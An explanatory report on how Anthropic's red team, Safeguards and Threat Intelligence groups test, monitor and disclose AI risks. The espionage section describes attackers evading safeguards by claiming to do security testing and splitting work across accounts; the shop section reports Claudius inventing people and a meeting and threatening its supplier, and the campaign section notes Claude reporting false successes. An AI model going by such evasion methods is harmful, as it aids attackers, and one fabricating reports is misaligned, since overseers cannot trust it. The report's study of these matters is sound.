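The second change followed from a mistake. Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons were supposed to protect its models starting in May 2025, but they did not run on chats with the company's contractors until April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this the most serious problem in the report. Contractors are easier to identify than anonymous customers, so the danger was probably smaller than the figure of 133 million suggests. But for eleven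 months, Anthropic did not notice that its best-known safety decision had not taken full effect.

In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz says he had expected little from these reports but changed his mind. He found that Anthropic had volunteered a lot of new and sometimes alarming information, and he was moderately reassured, provided the company wasn't leaving out the worst. But the disclosure about the classifiers wasn't entirely voluntary, because a policy rule that Anthropic had introduced six months earlier requires each report to cover noteworthy departures from the protections described in the previous one.

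Outsiders still have a small part in this. The Future of Life Institute counted 36 pages on dangerous abilities and two on external evaluations in the 122-page system card for Claude 4. Anthropic says it is working towards regular outside review of its Risk Reports, but calls this an experiment because no established organisations or procedures exist for it.

When METR reviewed one section of the February 2026 Risk Report, it saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, read a draft of an internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to point out where its conclusions drew on evidence that the public can't see.

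An outside reviewer's conclusions don't bind the company. Under the policy, reviewers can publish their disagreements, and Anthropic intends their judgements to "carry significant weight" with the public and its employees. The chief executive and the RSO still decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the model. They must publish the next Risk Report by the middle of February 2027.

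## How does it divide the work with Safeguards and Threat Intelligence?

When Anthropic decides that a model needs stronger protections, most of the work passes from the Frontier Red Team to Safeguards. Safeguards writes the rules for using Claude, builds the systems that enforce them and tests whether those systems work. Threat Intelligence investigates the people who misuse Claude. All three groups also do some of one another's jobs.

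### What Safeguards does

Safeguards writes Anthropic's Usage Policy, the rules for how customers may use Claude. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the team asks outside specialists in subjects such as terrorism and child safety where the rules might fail, then tries difficult prompts on the model. During the 2024 US election, it worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, to learn when Claude might give outdated information. It then added a banner directing people with voting questions to a more reliable source.

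Safeguards also influences training and tests new products. Before Anthropic released a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, the team found that the tool could help people write and send spam. Safeguards then built new detection methods and a way to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts.

After a release, classifiers scan conversations as they happen. If one detects that a user may be trying to write malware, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's answer or, in a few kinds of cases, stop the answer. Safeguards can also warn users or close their accounts. Some misuse doesn't show up in a single message. For example, one post from a fake political campaign looks much like any other post. To find such misuse, a model summarises each of an account's interactions and then analyses the summaries together.

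False alarms matter much more to Safeguards than to the Frontier Red Team. If the red team wrongly suspects a model, colleagues may lose a few days checking. But Anthropic's classifiers process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, so even a tiny error rate would disrupt a lot of innocent work.

### Threat Intelligence and the reporting lines

Threat Intelligence looks for the most serious misuse, including patterns that the automated systems miss. Its investigators might start from a sudden spike in an account's activity, then compare what they find with outside reports or with talk on hacker forums.

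In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described Threat Intelligence as a dedicated team that "works within our Safeguards organization". This appears to be the latest clear public statement of the team's place in the company. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report credits the team without identifying its parent organisation. Anthropic (2026) lists automating attack investigations as a Safeguards goal in its October roadmap, which weakly suggests that the arrangement hasn't changed. The evidence is weak because the roadmap is organised by subject and many of its goals cut across reporting lines.

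The Frontier Red Team has been part of the Anthropic Institute since March 2026. If Threat Intelligence is still in Safeguards, the people who predict misuse now work in a different part of the company from those who find it.

### From a classified test to a classifier

In the nuclear work, for example, one group's findings were turned into protections by another. In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration began testing whether Claude 3 Sonnet could help people develop nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The agency later extended the pilot to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

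After a year of testing, the agency gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. It prepared the list at a classification level that let the company use it. Anthropic credits its Policy and Safeguards teams with turning the list into a classifier.

The classifier was awkward to check because the agency had to protect secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. So Anthropic generated artificial prompts, some concerning and some harmless, numbering more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The agency checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly, and Anthropic refined the system and repeated the process.

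In this preliminary test, the classifier flagged none of the harmless prompts and caught 94.8 percent of the harmful ones. It labelled the other 5.2 percent as benign, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) noted. The classifier's overall accuracy was 96.2 percent.

The absence of false alarms is only weak evidence that the classifier rarely makes them. Together, the percentages imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, so a set of 300 would include only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless conversations would make no mistakes on 80 of them about one time in five. In real use, most people asking about nuclear weapons are students, journalists or curious people. If one such conversation in 1,000 were dangerous, a 2 percent error rate would produce about 20 false alarms for every dangerous conversation.

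Anthropic deployed the classifier as an experiment on a share of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it wrongly flagged some people who were only discussing them. Safeguards' summarising system reviewed the flagged conversations together and correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic reported that the classifier performed well on real conversations but published no error rates for them.

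Anthropic published the full account on the Frontier Red Team's blog, although Policy and Safeguards had built the classifier and the government's experts had done the initial testing. Anthropic didn't specify in the account what the red team contributed. The company planned to share the method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum.

### The espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Threat Intelligence uncovered a group of hackers who were using Claude to break into other organisations' systems. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. Graham described the campaign to Congress three months later, and his testimony is in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

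The hackers had built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A human operator chose a target. Claude then surveyed the target's systems, searched for weaknesses with third-party security tools, tried to break in and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including foreign governments and global companies, and succeeded in a handful of cases.

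Graham estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, the equivalent of a ten-person team with one human manager. People still approved the important steps. They also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes invented passwords or reported successes that hadn't happened. The attack techniques weren't new.

To get past the safeguards, the hackers told Claude that they were doing legitimate security testing. They also split the job among many accounts so that each piece looked harmless, and hid their traffic behind a network they controlled.

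Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. It used several automated systems to detect suspicious activity, including classifiers and YARA rules, patterns that security analysts use to recognise malware. After one of these systems flagged the activity, people took over. During the next ten days they banned the accounts, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

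The hackers' schedule was part of the evidence for China's involvement. They worked Chinese business hours, stopped for lunch, and took Chinese national holidays off. An impostor could copy those habits, but Anthropic also relied on technical evidence and the hackers' choice of targets, and expressed high confidence in its conclusion.

Anthropic used what it had learned to improve its cyber classifiers. It also began prototyping systems for early detection of attacks that an AI model carries out largely by itself.

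### What Graham told Congress

Graham testified to two House subcommittees on December 17, 2025, that his team's job is to build "an early warning system for advanced risks from AI". In his written statement, he called the team an internal research team that evaluates cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomy, mainly in Claude but sometimes in other companies' models.

Graham used "my team" for that research, and "we" or "Anthropic" when describing how the company caught the hackers. This fits the division of labour, though a listener could easily have missed the distinction. The chairman, Andy Ogles, had introduced him as someone whose work includes "developing safeguards to detect and disrupt malicious activity", which better describes the work of the other two groups.

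There is no public explanation of why Anthropic sent Graham rather than an investigator. One likely reason is that he could put the attack in context. He called it "one data point on a trendline" that his team had followed since late 2022. When Ogles asked whether the campaign was an early warning, Graham gave the kind of forecast his team exists to make, saying that attacks could grow in scale and that models might become good enough to find new methods.

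The campaign was also useful evidence for policies that Anthropic wanted. Graham asked for more government testing of models, better channels for sharing threat intelligence and more support for defenders. He also argued for keeping advanced chips out of China, because Chinese companies with similar computing power could train models at least as good at hacking.

Representative Seth Magaziner asked why detection had taken two weeks. He suggested that a request for help finding one's own vulnerabilities should be flagged immediately. Security staff make that request every day, so such a rule would constantly interrupt the defenders Graham wanted to help. Graham acknowledged that such deception is "one of the key issues with cybersecurity". A better capability test wouldn't solve the problem, because it wouldn't identify who is making the request.

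### Where the boundary blurs

Safeguards also tests what models can do. It wrote in 2025 that it works with governments and private companies on "AI capability uplift testing" for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also defines threat models, as the Frontier Red Team did in its first biology project.

The teams may differ in what they do next, because Safeguards goes on to assess how well its protections work against the same threats. But Anthropic's job advertisement for a manager of biological tests in Safeguards suggests that the boundary isn't firm.

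The red team also uses the investigators' material. A June 2026 study on the team's blog examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and Threat Intelligence had found the accounts. The study concluded that technical skill no longer separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones, but skill at orchestrating AI does. Anthropic then updated its classifiers to detect the highest-risk users.

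Graham described Anthropic's work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation as a major part of his team's partnership with the government. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), published by Anthropic, describes the same work, along with its British equivalent, as a way to improve protections. Both descriptions can be true, since the government teams had access to Anthropic's systems at various stages of development.

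Some overlap between the teams is useful, because people building classifiers need to know which answers are dangerous, and people testing models need to know what criminals are trying to do. But outsiders often can't tell which team is responsible for a particular test, or whom to blame if nobody ran it.

### Who attacks the classifiers

In its October 2024 plans, Anthropic said it would regularly update its classifiers with what it learned from monitoring, incidents, the bug bounty programme, and internal and external red teams. The bounty programme's hundreds of participants were useful, but Anthropic expected it might eventually face state-backed attackers with large teams devoted to getting past its protections.

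In February 2026, Anthropic therefore set a company goal of matching the bounty hunters with its own method by January 1, 2027. It called this "world-class internal red-teaming" but didn't publicly assign it to the Frontier Red Team.

The company met the goal on October 6, 2026, with an automated system. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) explains that the company compared the system with bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. Across 24 combinations of eight questions and three classifier generations, the system beat the best human submission in 23 and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks or months.

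The comparison was fair in that the people and the automated system attacked the same classifiers with the same questions. But Anthropic wrote the test and judged the result, and beating bounty hunters doesn't show that the system is as good as a team working for a government. The result is also a little worrying, because if Anthropic can automate the search for jailbreaks, a well-funded attacker may be able to as well.

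Testing a classifier by attacking it also can't reveal that someone forgot to switch it on. Anthropic's biology classifiers didn't cover its contractors' chats for eleven months. The Next Web describes a second failure on the same platforms, in which a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work. One of those models, Mythos Preview, was available this way for about two weeks without the blocking classifiers. Anthropic found out from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained the problem within 90 minutes.

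The company now also aims to have a system by January 2027 that can investigate attacks with little or no human involvement, starting with possible cyberattacks on some of its products. At the hearing, Representative Morgan Luttrell had asked what would happen if AI replaced people in this process, given that finding the Chinese campaign had required them. Graham replied that he was "enormously optimistic" about using AI for this. Automation would let Anthropic examine many more cases, but mistakes could have serious consequences because an investigation can end with a banned customer or a public accusation against a government.

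### Predicted misuse and actual misuse

Readers can compare the red team's warnings with what people have done by using Threat Intelligence's September 2026 report. Only two of the seven kinds of misuse it covers, cyber operations and biological misuse, are among the three subjects Graham listed for Congress. The third subject, autonomy, is mostly about what models might do by themselves, so a report on human misuse would be unlikely to include it.

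Some of the largest operations were in other areas. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 in a campaign by the Chinese company Alibaba to copy Claude's abilities. It also found a network of dating apps that used over 4,700 AI personas to talk to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) opened with a suspected Russian espionage campaign and the copying by Chinese companies. The red team wasn't set up to measure dangers like copying, though Anthropic's research suggests that a copied model can acquire dangerous abilities without the safeguards.

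The team's predictions were best on hacking, though they gave little warning. In March 2025 Anthropic wrote that its models showed "early warning" signs in cybersecurity but fell short of substantially raising national security risks. Six months later it was investigating the Chinese hacking campaign. More capable models had come out in between, so the March judgement may have been correct when the company made it. The team had also identified the right mechanism, because the Chinese group's framework did much the same job as the toolkit in the team's own experiments on simulated networks.

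By September 2026, Anthropic reported that this way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. The suspected Russian group used AI agents to test its malware against security products and rebuild it until they could no longer detect it. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

The cases also suggest that difficult technical tests measure only part of the danger. One criminal downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. Finding one password this way takes little skill, but checking that many apps by hand would be hopeless. Anthropic argues that the speed and scale AI brings to every stage of an attack are a greater risk than its ability to write new exploits.

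Splitting up the work, as the Chinese group had done, still helped attackers a year later. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian user, but the safeguards were less consistent when the user spread the work over smaller, later sessions.

**Biology.** Anthropic's tests suggested that 2025 models couldn't meaningfully help sophisticated users with dangerous research, so Safeguards aimed its classifiers mostly at novices trying to recreate known weapons. But the people in all five biology cases Anthropic found were working scientists. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them intended harm.

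| Research | What happened with the biology classifier |
|---|---|
| Altering the chikungunya virus, at a military institute | It blocked the grant application, but Claude later helped edit research from the project |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | It kept the work off stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 |
| How viruses related to smallpox evade the immune system | It didn't block the request, and Claude Opus 5 drafted a full grant application in about an hour |
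| A collection of animal venom toxins, with drug development as the stated aim | It let most of the work through, by design |
| Computer redesign of toxins for a national programme | It let most of the work through, by design |

The cases show that the classifiers were reasonably good at protecting the subjects Safeguards had chosen, but experts were getting help with work just outside those subjects. The cases don't prove that Anthropic was wrong to worry about novices, because Anthropic chose them for being notable, and a novice whom the classifier stops at the first question may never attract an investigator.

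Anthropic had already put broader restrictions on Claude Fable 5, because its tests could no longer rule out that recent models would help experts. Anthropic concluded from the cases that a classifier can't reliably tell a drug developer from someone designing a poison, and that it should offer its models' most advanced biological abilities only to vetted users. Vetting is also difficult. The chikungunya researchers reached Claude through a platform that hid their location, and the platform's operator regained access within days of a ban. The operator also used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse.

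Threat Intelligence led the work on conventional weapons, and the Frontier Red Team followed. Threat Intelligence found six cases of people using Claude for weapons software, procurement or intelligence. In one, a group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket. Their test launch apparently failed, and within hours they asked Claude why.

On the day the misuse report came out, the Frontier Red Team published new tests in *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026). In one test, a model writes software to guide a simulated drone into a vehicle. Claude Opus 5's software hit a parked, brightly coloured car in 80 percent of launches, but its success rate across all settings was only 20 percent. No model's software could reliably hit a camouflaged or evasive target.

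The team acknowledged that a simulation can't replace tests with real hardware. Investigators had already found people doing this work, so the team didn't rely on the scores to prove that the threat was real. The scores add a way to track how quickly models are improving, including models from other companies that Threat Intelligence can't monitor. Anthropic has since introduced classifiers for explosives and weapons development.

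Investigators can't see everything that happens on Claude either. Some customers have "zero data retention" agreements, under which Anthropic doesn't keep their conversations. The chikungunya platform used such a service to hide what its users were doing. Anthropic has said that offering these agreements to every customer would make misuse much harder to detect. In May 2026 it announced a major project to change how it retains data for certain future models.

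## What does it publish, and what does it hold back?

Anthropic expects the Frontier Red Team to publicise its findings widely as well as report them internally. According to Goldman, similar groups at other AI companies have no such duty. Graham said he knew of no other team with the job of finding these risks as fast as possible "and telling the world about them". Co-founder Jack Clark hoped publishing would draw other people into the work. Outside experts told Goldman that publishing was also good for Anthropic's business.

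Some findings would help an attacker, so the duty to publish has limits. Graham said the team had "worked out a bunch of kinks" about which information is too sensitive to share and who should deal with it.

### Before the blog

For its first two and a half years, the team had no outlet of its own. Anthropic filed the 2023 post about the biology pilot under "Announcements" on its main website and the March 2025 progress post under "Policy". The second post covered a year of work, so some results were old by the time the public saw them.

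In June 2024 the company also published an overview of its red-teaming methods. Lazzaro (2024), in *Anthropic calls for AI red teaming to be standardized*, welcomed it because people talked much more about the results of red teaming than about how companies did it.

### The blog

The team's blog, red.anthropic.com, covers what the most capable AI models mean for national security. Anthropic says the blog is for policymakers, civil society and other AI researchers, and modelled it on the informal research updates of its Alignment Science and Interpretability groups. It has the same layout as the *Alignment Science Blog*, which lists short studies by month with a sentence or two about each.

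The blog most likely opened in August 2025. Goldman, who had met Graham and Keane Lucas that month, wrote in early September that the team had launched it "last month". But the earliest posts are from June, including Anthropic's *LLMs with cyber toolkits can conduct multistage cyber operations* (2025), dated June 13. The team probably launched the site with work it had finished earlier in the summer, though it could have put the site up quietly in June and announced it in August.

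Other teams at Anthropic can occasionally post on the blog, so a post there isn't always the red team's work. The same is true of the main website, where Anthropic now publishes many of the team's articles under the label "Frontier Red Team". Anthropic put that label on its July 2026 disclosure of Claude's break-ins, although the text doesn't mention the team. Nicholas Carlini, who was on the Safeguards team in February 2026, is the first-named author of the April post about Claude Mythos Preview.

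By late November 2026, the team's page on the main site listed 38 articles. Of the seven research groups that Anthropic lists there, only Alignment had more, with 51. The team also has a newsletter.

### What the posts are about

Most of the team's posts are about cybersecurity. Of nine posts from 2025, four were about cybersecurity, three about Claude running a shop or helping people program a robot dog, one about biology and one about nuclear weapons. Of 14 from 2026, ten were about cybersecurity, two about cryptography, one about the robot dog and one about conventional weapons. These counts are rough because they omit at least 15 of the 38 articles, but Anthropic's descriptions of the team's research have changed in the same direction. The blog's introduction lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems, while the newer page on the main site has "national security" in place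 of biosecurity.

Many of the posts report test results, which outsiders can check most easily when somebody else wrote the test. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) ran Claude on ExploitBench, a hacking test by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, and gave those researchers all the results and transcripts to verify. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues also released the software and data for another test, which the team had helped develop, so that others could repeat it.

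Experiments like the shop are harder to repeat and more useful for showing what can go wrong. Other posts are warnings, such as one about GLM-5.3, another developer's model, which has strong hacking abilities and no meaningful safeguards. The team also announces tools, including the scanner for open-source software.

Anthropic also takes findings to the press. In February 2026 it told Axios first that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). In July, Graham warned Fox Business' audience that AI models could hack devices and steal money, as Revell reported.

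### Biology and nuclear weapons

Anthropic publishes scores and experts' general verdicts from its biology tests but withholds the details that would most help an attacker. Nobody can issue a patch for a method of making a pathogen, so the mistake of publishing one couldn't be undone. Without those details, outsiders can't check the findings, as was also the case with the 2023 pilot.

Readers sometimes can't tell what kind of information is missing. The table of contents in Anthropic's first Risk Report under its current safety policy lists one item only as "[Appendix redacted]". The company's August 2026 report has a section on the scope of its redactions.

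The public knows even less about the classified nuclear tests. Goldman reported only that the models "could not" reveal sensitive nuclear information. The government decides what is secret about these tests, so Anthropic probably couldn't publish much more even if it wanted to.

### How a software flaw becomes public

The usual practice is coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw in a program tells its maintainers privately and gives them time to fix it before publishing the details. Anthropic now has to do this on a very large scale, because Claude finds flaws much faster than people can check them.

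Anthropic (2026) tracks the work on a public dashboard. Claude first reports a crash or suspected flaw, which Anthropic calls a candidate. Anthropic passes some candidates to one of six outside security firms. The firm tries to reproduce the problem, rates its severity and, if the flaw is real, writes a report for the maintainers.

Other candidates go straight to the maintainers without this check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. The team's work on the Firefox browser shows why maintainers might want that. Three Anthropic researchers confirmed Claude's first bug, then reported it with a proposed fix. According to Anthropic, Claude had found 50 more inputs that crashed the program by the time they submitted the report. Mozilla then encouraged the researchers to send everything in bulk.

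The dashboard's totals have grown quickly since it opened in May 2026. The May figures below come from two outsiders who wrote in its first weeks. Coopersmith (2026), an Oracle engineer, wrote *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, wrote *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*.

| Stage | May 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
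|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported after an outside firm's check | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported without that check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Total reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

Coopersmith pointed out that when Anthropic calls these flaws "disclosed", it means they have been reported to the maintainers, but most are still secret.

The outside firms judged 94.2 percent of the 6,376 candidates they reviewed to be real. That rate may not hold for the rest, because Anthropic sends the firms the most serious-looking candidates first. The 94.2 percent also includes duplicates and real bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, though a slow one.

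By that measure, progress has been modest. Maintainers had fixed about 12 percent of the reported flaws by November, up from 6 percent in May. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by May 22, nearly 1,000 of those early reports would still have no known fix after five months. The number may be smaller because some of those reports were probably duplicates. The list of candidates grew by about 15,000, but the number of reports grew by only about 3,500. Anthropic blames the shortage of people to check findings, and the maintainers are busy too.

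### When the deadline passes

For flaws reported to maintainers before the end of 2026, Anthropic aims to publish the details after 90 days. For flaws reported from January 1, 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens this to 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for others. If someone is already exploiting a flaw, the target is seven days. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for two more weeks. If maintainers don't reply within 15 days, Anthropic takes the flaw to an outside coordinator.

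A patch can end the waiting period early. The company still generally holds back the full technical details for another 30 days to give users time to install the fix.

Garrity thought an earlier version of these rules contradicted itself. That version called for sharing details after 90 days or once a patch was out, whichever came first, but also for waiting 45 days after a patch. The most likely reading is that Anthropic publishes an outline first and the full details later. The new version has the same two clauses with shorter periods, so it is no clearer.

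The rules limited what the April 2026 post on Mythos Preview could include. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain step by step how an attacker could remotely crash a machine using a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system, which had already been patched. They also describe a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' programs apart, but don't name the product because its makers hadn't fixed it. More than 99 percent of the flaws they had found were still unpatched, and they conceded that this made some of their claims hard to verify.

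### What the hashes prove

Anthropic partly addresses this by publishing a hash of each finding, a short code that a program computes from the full text of the report. Changing one character of the report would change the code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the report. The dashboard lists 7,349 of these hashes.

Until Anthropic has told the maintainers about a flaw, the ledger shows only the hash and a date. It then adds the flaw's severity and, once the disclosure period is over, the project's name and the type of flaw. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that anyone can at that point download the original text, compute the hash and check whether it matches. Anthropic never removes a hash, even when it withdraws the finding, so it can't delete its mistakes unnoticed.

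A matching hash proves that Anthropic hasn't changed its report since publishing the hash. It doesn't prove that the flaw was real or serious. It also doesn't prove when Claude found the flaw, because the dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared.

The severity of the unpublished flaws is also uncertain. In April the team estimated that it had more than 1,000 additional critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones, if the first 198 reviewed reports were typical. Reviewers had agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating in 89 percent of those reports. By June, according to Garrity, Anthropic had acknowledged that Claude tended to rate flaws as more severe than outside reviewers did. He also criticised the company for not publishing the measurements behind the ratings.

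Garrity found other problems in June. The ledger had barely changed in its first three weeks, ten findings were still unpublished after the 90-day deadline, and a FreeBSD flaw from the original Mythos announcement was missing. That flaw was on the dashboard by November, along with dozens of others. Anthropic had also lowered three of its totals after discovering that many reports were duplicates. It is a good sign that Anthropic corrected the inflated figures in public.

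### Does publishing help attackers?

Carlini and colleagues compare language models with fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of random inputs to find flaws. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now an essential tool for defenders. The team expects AI to become one too in the long run, but admits that attackers could have the advantage first, particularly if AI companies release their models carelessly.

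The comparison is reasonable for software because defenders can act on what they learn, though they have to act quickly. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* warns that AI models are very good at using a patch to work out how to attack systems that don't have it yet. Withholding the technical details after a patch is released therefore probably protects users less than it used to.

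Keeping an unpatched flaw secret is also risky, because someone else may find it. Garrity expected other researchers to use AI to rediscover many of the flaws Claude had found, and feared that attackers would too. That is a good argument for the shorter deadlines in 2027. But unless maintainers fix flaws much faster, Anthropic will have to publish many serious unpatched flaws or make a lot of exceptions.

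The team's description of its method may be more useful to attackers than any one flaw. In the April post, the team explained that it asks Claude to rank a program's files by how likely they are to contain bugs, has separate copies examine the most promising ones, and has another copy check the results. The main prompt is little more than a request to find a vulnerability. Skilled attackers could have worked this out, and defenders need to know it, so publishing it was probably right. At the time, only vetted organisations could use Mythos Preview, but by November anyone could try the same method with GLM-5.3.

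Too much secrecy can also keep defenders from getting information they need. Project Glasswing, the programme for Mythos Preview's vetted partners, at first restricted what partners could tell others about the flaws they found. In May 2026 Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote to Amodei that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks, Quartz (2026) reported. Critics argued that the restriction put smaller organisations at a disadvantage. Anthropic loosened it that month, and The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reported that financial regulators had privately pressed for the change.

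Cryptography is harder, because the flaw may be in the mathematics itself. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The joint statement doesn't credit the Frontier Red Team. The affected systems need to be replaced with ones based on different mathematics, and both companies aim to finish replacing theirs in the first half of 2027. They told the US government about the weaknesses, consulted it about what to disclose and when, and are withholding their methods. They argue that looking for such weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

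Five days earlier, Anthropic had published other results, including an attack on a newer kind of cryptography. It had shown them to outside specialists two weeks in advance. Their report, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), concluded that using the attack against current US standards would take vastly more computation than the best earlier methods, which are already impractical. No comparable public review exists for the weaknesses the companies are withholding, so outsiders have to rely on the companies and the government for the assurance that the public faces no immediate threat.

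## How did its remit widen in 2025 and after?

Until early 2025, nearly everything the Frontier Red Team published came from pre-release tests of what models could do. That year the team also began real-world trials of Claude in hacking contests, an office shop and a warehouse with a robot dog. From autumn 2025 it put more effort into defence, and by summer 2026 it was publishing attacks on cryptography.

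### Hacking contests for people

Most of the contests were capture-the-flag events, which were close to the team's usual work. Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025) reports that Keane Lucas first entered Claude in one on a whim, when he realised that Carnegie Mellon's PicoCTF had started. Anthropic's own list of contests begins a month earlier, with a defensive contest that the company calls a preliminary experiment.

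Public contests have some advantages over private tests. The problems are new, so the model can't have seen the answers in training, and the organisers rank it against hundreds or thousands of human teams. Most contests also last for days, so they test whether a model can keep working. Anthropic reported results from seven such contests, all in 2025. In the two defensive ones, students protect a network while the organisers' hackers attack it.

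| Contest | Problems solved | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Western college cyber defence qualifier, February | (defensive) | 10th of 28 |
| PicoCTF, March | 32 of 41 | 297th of 10,460 |
| Hack The Box, AI against humans, March | 19 of 20 | 30th of 161 |
| Western college cyber defence regional, March | (defensive) | 6th of 9 |
| PlaidCTF, April | None | Not given |
| DEF CON qualifier, April | None | Not given |
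| Airbnb's invitational, June | 15 of 30 | 39th of about 180 |

Anthropic's summary says Claude "often" finished in the top quarter, which is a little generous, because it did so in three of the seven competitions. The PicoCTF result is also less impressive than it looks, because more than a third of the registered teams solved nothing. Among teams that solved at least one problem, Claude was in the top 5 percent, which is still very good for a contest aimed at high school students. Claude's scores of zero are less damning than they look, at least at PlaidCTF, where about 70 percent of the teams also solved nothing.

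Claude solved easy problems quickly and then got stuck. In Airbnb's contest, it solved 13 problems in the first hour and was in fourth place, but solved only two more in the next two days.

Claude also needed very little supervision. The researcher running it at the Hack The Box event was moving house, started it 32 minutes late, and went back to carrying boxes while it worked. Anthropic calculated that if Claude had started on time, it would have come 22nd overall, and first instead of fourth among the eight AI teams. Several copies of Claude worked on different problems at once, so the result doesn't compare one model with one person, though an attacker could also run several copies.

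Claude failed in some ways that no person would have. One server in a defensive contest showed an animated aquarium to anyone who logged in. The fish, drawn in text characters, filled Claude's working memory. The software then summarised the session for a fresh copy of Claude, and the goal of logging in was lost. In the February qualifier, Claude eventually drifted into semi-philosophical musing and stopped working, and Anthropic doesn't fully understand why.

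Claude's defensive placings are hard to interpret because attackers targeted it less aggressively than they targeted the human teams in the qualifier, and in the regional it didn't have to protect physical equipment such as security cameras. Anthropic concluded that automating simple attacks would make defense harder in the near term, since an attacker needs to succeed only once.

### A shop that lost money

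Around the same time, the team and Andon Labs put Claude 3.7 Sonnet in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The model, nicknamed Claudius, had instructions to make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices, looked for suppliers online and dealt with customers on Slack, the office chat system. People from Andon Labs restocked the shop and, without telling Claudius, also acted as its wholesaler.

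According to Anthropic, Claudius was good at finding unusual products and refused orders for sensitive items, but it ran the shop badly. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius sold them for less than it had paid. For a while it told customers to send money to an account that didn't exist. It also gave discount codes to people who pressed for them. An employee pointed out that nearly all its customers worked at Anthropic and so qualified for the staff discount. Claudius agreed and announced it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

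On March 31, 2025, Claudius described a conversation with someone at Andon Labs who didn't exist. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another company to do the restocking. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that it was a language model, it tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security department. It returned to normal after inventing a meeting in which security had explained the episode as an April Fool's joke. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode.

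The team's interest in shopkeeping comes from its work on autonomy. A model that can earn money without supervision could finance a criminal's other activities, and a more advanced one might gather resources for itself. Running a shop also tests whether a model can stay on a job for weeks, which the short automated tests don't. Anthropic was optimistic even though the shop had lost money. It thought that better tools and instructions would fix most of Claudius's mistakes and that AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon".

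The second round partly supported it. In December 2025 Anthropic reported that the shop, now run by newer models (Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5), had mostly stopped having losing weeks and had expanded to New York and London. Claudius now had software to track customers and could always see what it had paid for an item. One of the most useful changes was a simple rule to check prices and delivery times before quoting them.

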